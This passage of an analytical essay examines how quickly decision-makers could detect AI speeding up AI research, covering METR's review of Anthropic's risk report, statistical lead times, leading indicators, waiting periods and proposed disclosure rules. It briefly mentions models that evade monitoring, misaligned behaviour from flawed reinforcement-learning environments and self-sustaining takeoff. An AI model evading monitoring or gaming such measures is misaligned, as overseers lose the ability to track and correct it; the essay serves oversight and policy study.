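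METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

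Both descriptions were accurate. A value of 1.97 is below 2, but no available method could measure the pace precisely enough to tell the two apart. If the true pace were 1.9 times the old one of 15 points a year, it would fall short of a doubling by only 1.5 points a year. By the joined-line formula, with scatter of 3 points and 4.25 records a year, it would take about two and a half years to show that the pace was less than double. Even with half the scatter, it would take more than a year and a half.

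The conclusion therefore depends on how sure a company has to be before it acts. The next table treats METR's interval as a rough probability distribution and keeps its relative width fixed.

| Act when the chance of a true ratio above 2 reaches | Central estimate at which this happens |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 95% | 2.6 |

METR's estimate of 1.9 corresponds to a roughly 40% chance of a doubling. A company that wanted a precautionary warning at 20% would already have acted, while one that wanted strong proof would wait until the estimate reached 2.6. Anthropic's policy mentions observing or expecting a doubling but doesn't specify how confident the company must be.

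The choice of baseline alone can also determine whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold. Anthropic's trend line up to Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year, while Anterola and colleagues used a baseline of 16.4 for the same index. Dividing the recent rate of 29 points a year by these baselines gives 2.1 and 1.8. The figures may not be on exactly the same scale, because Anthropic refits the index as new data arrive.

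The policy is also unclear about how much of the acceleration AI must cause. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one. If the policy requires AI to account for the full doubling, total progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace at that same share. Cotra reads the policy as requiring an overall doubling that is plausibly due to AI, and concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

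In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. The company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It could therefore declare the threshold met without settling whether the measured ratio was above or below 2. But Anthropic keeps the evidence for its forecast private, so outsiders are even less able to check it than they are to check a slope.

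## How much lead time decision-makers have had and could have

Anthropic declared its threshold met about 13 months after the start of the period in which METR measured faster progress. It announced new limits on its own research 20 days later, so most of the delay came from detecting the speedup. A government would take far longer than 20 days to respond, so it would need to know about the speedup much sooner.

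### Where the months go

Faster research doesn't show up in benchmark scores until it produces a better model. The developer has to train that model and often uses it internally before releasing it. Evaluators then test it, but they need results from several more models to confirm that the trend's slope has changed. Someone then has to publish the result, and decision-makers have to act on it.

| Stage | 2024 change, across the industry | 2025 change, at Anthropic |
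|---|---|---|
| Estimated date of the change | April 2024, though September also fits | October 2025 |
| New kind of model in internal use | before September 2024 | first quarter of 2026 |
| Developer announces the model | 12 September 2024 (o1-preview) | April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| First published sign of a faster trend | March 2025 | April 2026 |
| Enough data to confirm it | August 2025 | by late October 2026 |
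| Estimate published | December 2025 | 5 November 2026 |
| Developer acts | no clear case | 30 November 2026 |

In both cases, waiting for more models took the longest, at 11 months after the first reasoning models and about six months after Mythos Preview. How early someone could know also depended on their access.

| Who | First sign | Usable estimate | Months from the change to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
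| Developers, 2024 | by September 2024 | not public | unknown |
| Evaluators, 2024 | by March 2025 | December 2025 | 20 |
| Public, 2024 | March 2025 | December 2025 | 20 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | end of 2025 | August 2026 | 10 |
| METR, 2025 | April 2026 | late October 2026 | 12 |
| Public, 2025 | April 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 13 |

Private access to Anthropic's evidence didn't give METR an early warning of the acceleration. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic began sharing this evidence on 6 March 2026, including some results of its monitoring for an acceleration. That was about five months after the date METR later used for the start of the faster pace. METR judged that the private information, which included capability index scores, pointed towards lower risk from Claude Opus 4.6. The trend up to Opus 4.6 still looked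 straight, so private access to it couldn't reveal an acceleration.

Better arrangements could still confirm a speed-up months earlier. The next table compares two ways of confirming that the rate of progress has suddenly doubled from 15.5 index points a year. It assumes that developers use a model internally for two months before release, and that evaluators inside the developer get twice as many data points because their data includes unreleased models.

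| Step | Public data | Evaluators inside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the release | 2 months | none |
| Collect enough records | 10 months | 8 months |
| Finish the analysis and publish | 4 months | 1 week |
| Total | 16 months | about 8 months |

The last step uses the gap from August to December 2025 for public data, and the week between the end of METR's assessment and its publication for the inside route. Even on the inside route, eight months pass while records accumulate. Saving more time requires a signal that doesn't depend on finished models.

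### Signals from the research process

Long before its next model is ready, a developer can measure how its staff work. In its May 2026 review, METR asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators of this kind.

Randomised experiments are the most rigorous way to measure how much AI helps. In METR's first experiment, using data from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with an interval of 2% to 39%. METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI. For the ten developers from the first experiment, AI cut the time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

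METR considers the new results unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

This bias gets worse as AI improves, so the experiment could miss the change it is meant to detect. Suppose AI saves 20% of the time on six of ten equally long tasks and 80% on the other four. The true average saving is 44%, but if developers keep those four tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is 20%. If the saving on those four later rises to 95%, the true average becomes 50%, but the measured saving is still 20%. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or fixed tasks that developers can't choose.

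Code is easier to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code as in earlier years. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, worked out what this might mean for research. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives

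research output per person = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times the old level.

The answer barely depends on how well extra code can replace other research work. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code more than important code. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

Research also needs computing power for experiments, so progress speeds up less than researchers' output does. Kwa cites an estimate that progress rises with the 0.55 power of output, which means 2.8 times the output would make progress 1.8 times as fast. The table applies the same formula to earlier quarters. Its last column allows for wordier code, because developers in METR's first experiment wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task with AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6).

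| Quarter | Code merged per person, relative to 2021–2024 | Implied pace of progress | If AI code is 1.8 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last of 2025 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| First of 2026 | 5.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Second of 2026 | 8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Anthropic could have seen a weak signal at the end of 2025, about three months before it announced Mythos Preview. Outsiders didn't get the eightfold figure until June.

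The count can also mislead because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before, such as a viewer for a project's task list. A commenter on Kwa's post described a similar effect in product development, where a team can test more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much research AI agents can finish alone. In October 2026, they completed an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that success varied from 79% for checking training runs to 25% for code that runs finished models.

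Steady improvement, without any acceleration, could double the success rate in seven months. If the log odds of success rose at a constant rate, the success rate would go from 9% to 23%, 46% and 71% at seven-month intervals, with gains of 14, 23 and 25 percentage points. A change in the mix of tasks could also raise it. If agents did only the two kinds of work above, raising the share of training-run checks from 40% to 60% would lift overall success from 47% to 57% without a better model. In an earlier post of the same name, OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably won't keep up with such measures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

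Staff surveys are quick and inexpensive, but small changes in method can reverse the result. Anthropic based its February 2026 conclusion about Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "below 50%", which did not distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance. Five people initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that nobody thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, although one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR objected that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result towards lower risk.

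Todd reports that in the next survey, one of 18 employees thought Mythos Preview already qualified and four gave it a 50% chance of qualifying within three months. Those five employees are 28% of the group, up from 0% in the final result for Opus 4.6 but slightly below the 31% in the first answers. If the two surveys asked comparable questions, they can support either a sharp acceleration or none.

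Code counts, completed tasks and staff opinions all tend to rise when people simply use AI more, so agreement among them is weak confirmation of a speedup. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, of which compute efficiency would be a useful addition. It tracks how much computation a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, so it measures what research achieved regardless of how busy the researchers were.

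### How fast events might move

Whether eight months is soon enough depends on how quickly AI-driven research could speed itself up. In spring 2026, Todd cited estimates that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, much less than the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported. A 1.6-fold gain would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. The default version of a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts about two years from that point until takeoff, the start of a self-sustaining surge in AI research.

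Confirming that a slope has risen by a fifth takes 19 to 31 months, according to the earlier estimates. The slope would keep rising in this model, so an alarm would come sooner. But waiting to confirm the first small change could take up most of the two years.

Ord's equation, dA/dt = kA^r, allows a harsher test. With r above 1 and fixed computing power, the relative growth rate is

g(t) = g₀/(1 − t/T), with T = 1/((r − 1)g₀),

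where g₀ is the starting rate and T is the time at which growth becomes infinite. The pace has doubled when half of T has passed, and quadrupled when three-quarters has passed. The time left after a doubling therefore equals the time the doubling took. If it took 12 months, 12 remain, and the next doubling takes only six.

Steeper trends are easier to measure. If progress suddenly sped up from 29 to 58 points a year, confirming it would take about four months with a new trend line joined to the old one and about seven with a separate line. The speedup here would be gradual, though, so an alarm would probably leave decision-makers about six months or less.

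METR estimates roughly a doubling in a year for Anthropic. If a feedback loop of this kind caused all of it, the equation would leave about a year from October 2026. I would treat this as a stress test rather than a forecast, because human research or more reinforcement learning may explain part of the change.

| Response | Recent case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| A company changes its own rules | Anthropic, after METR's November findings | 25 days |
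| Outside review of a written risk report | METR, 6 March to 8 May 2026 | 9 weeks |
| Outside study with internal access | METR, 12 August to 5 November 2026 | 12 weeks |
| A state law | California's SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | about 12 months |
| A broader law | the EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | more than 3 years |

Six months is long enough for a company to act and for one outside study, but too short for either law. Governments have also been slow to collect the data. In March 2025, METR's advice on a US plan for AI recommended that the government measure how far leading developers had automated their research. Twenty months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still offered "an early outline" of possible legislation. A law could take effect in time only if legislators passed it beforehand and wrote the trigger into it.

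A waiting period gives decision-makers some time even if no alarm has signalled a speed-up. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and may lengthen it later.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested waits of 60 and 14 days in the AI Futures model. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and the 14-day wait by 37. The delays were this short because researchers could keep using the previous model, which was only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. Even over the six further model generations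 that Häggström assumes, 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days.

One study like METR's would fit within a delay of 126 days but not 37. Evaluators could use a single 14-day window only if they already worked inside the company and had their tests ready.

### When a weak alarm is worth acting on

Waiting for strong evidence makes sense if the only possible response is expensive. A company with cheaper options can respond to weak evidence and do more as the evidence gets stronger.

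Suppose an acceleration would cause a loss of 100 units if decision-makers did nothing. Waiting two weeks before using new models for research causes a loss of 1 unit and averts 20% of the loss from an acceleration. A delay with an outside review causes a loss of 5 and averts half. A long pause causes a loss of 25 and averts 90%. The expected loss for each option is the loss it causes plus the chance of an acceleration times the loss it doesn't avert. The chances in the table come from the earlier example, in which an acceleration had a 20% chance before any test.

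| Evidence | Chance of an acceleration | Do nothing | Two-week wait | Delay and review | Long pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 4% | 4 | 4.2 | 7 | 25.4 |
| Two weak signals disagree | 9% | 9 | 8.2 | 9.5 | 25.9 |
| One weak alarm | 37% | 37 | 30.6 | 23.5 | 28.7 |
| Alarm from a method with 5% false alarms | 82% | 82 | 66.6 | 46 | 33.2 |

Each response has the lowest cost in one of the four rows. The company should move to the next stronger response whenever the chance of an acceleration exceeds the extra cost divided by the extra loss averted. That threshold is 5% for the wait, 13% for the review and 50% for the long pause. If the possible loss were half as large, all three thresholds would double, and the long pause would never be worthwhile because its threshold would be 100%.

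With the same numbers, the best choice at 20% without a detector is the delay and review, which has an expected loss of 15. A detector with 90% power and a 38% false-alarm rate lowers this to 13.4, and cutting false alarms to 5% lowers it to 9.3. But if the better detector's alarm came so late that every response averted only half as much, the expected loss would be 16.6, which is worse than the 15 from acting at the start without a detector.

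A company bears the losses from its own pauses, but much of the loss from a missed acceleration would fall on other people. The company will therefore tend to demand more evidence before pausing than the public would want, which is a reason to agree with outsiders beforehand on what steps to take.

A cautious rule could act when the upper end of an interval passes 2. METR's main estimate was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so such a rule would already have applied. At the same relative width, the upper end reaches 2 when the central estimate is about 1.4. Halving the width would raise that central estimate to about 1.6, which would give a company a reason to measure its progress more precisely.

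The drawback of an upper-end rule is that it always triggers at first. Even if the ECI kept rising at its old pace, the slope of a separate line fitted to six months of new records would have an upper limit of about 2.8 times the old slope, falling to about 1.6 times after a year. A light response such as the two-week wait suits this rule, because the company could apply the wait from the start and lift it once the upper limit had fallen far enough.

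A rule can also rely on a forecast, as Anthropic's did on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said the model had not met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Acting on a forecast gains time, but it needs a stated method. Without one, a company could just as easily forecast that nothing will happen.

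Lead time also depends on which speedups the threshold counts. Anthropic's threshold counts only a speedup that AI plausibly caused. Kwa calculates that if computing power grew eightfold in two years, overall progress could be about five times as fast by the time AI's own contribution reached a twofold speedup. Evaluators would then have far less time to test each model, whatever the cause.

### What developers could report

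Pretraining loss could be one of the earliest shared signals, because a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning and release. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. So far, delays in disclosure have used up most of the lead time. Cotra and Denain found a bend in OpenAI's loss figures that dates from February 2026, but OpenAI published the data nine months later.

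Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve and arguing that loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, one problem is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, a gap of about a year's progress at Anthropic's old pace. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

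Kaplan also warns that a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence linking flawed reinforcement-learning environments to some recent incidents.

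Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a company could game a perplexity limit. Perplexity, another way of expressing loss, becomes infinite if a model assigns zero probability to something in the test text. A very capable model that never wrote the letter Z would therefore score as infinitely bad. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might have to inspect the training data and code to catch subtler ones. A limit would also let unused research advances accumulate, which could cause a sudden jump if a company broke it. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as a start.

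Kaplan would measure three things in addition to loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These cover more of the problem, but the first, unlike loss, can't be measured until the model is finished, and the last relies on the ambiguous signals described above.

Anthropic has separately proposed that developers publish how much of their research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also says it plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and check such figures.

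Computing power may be the easiest of these to audit. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log the purpose of every workload and the hours of chip time it uses. In their illustration, an unrestrained company spends 66% of its computing power on capabilities research, and one that has agreed to slow down spends 20%. They argue that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. A shift of 46 percentage points would be obvious at that accuracy, whereas a slope ratio of 1.9 is hard to tell from 2 even with good data.

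Companies have reasons to withhold all this information. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors can tell from the loss figures where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes standard indicators of AI's contribution to research and reporting methods that protect private data. Totals would protect secrets, but they could also hide one company's acceleration until it was large enough to change the total.

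*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes metrics like Chan and colleagues' as lagging proxies for automation, and points out that nobody has said which values would indicate too much risk. Without such thresholds, even a government that received accurate figures every month could start debating what to do only after the figures had risen.
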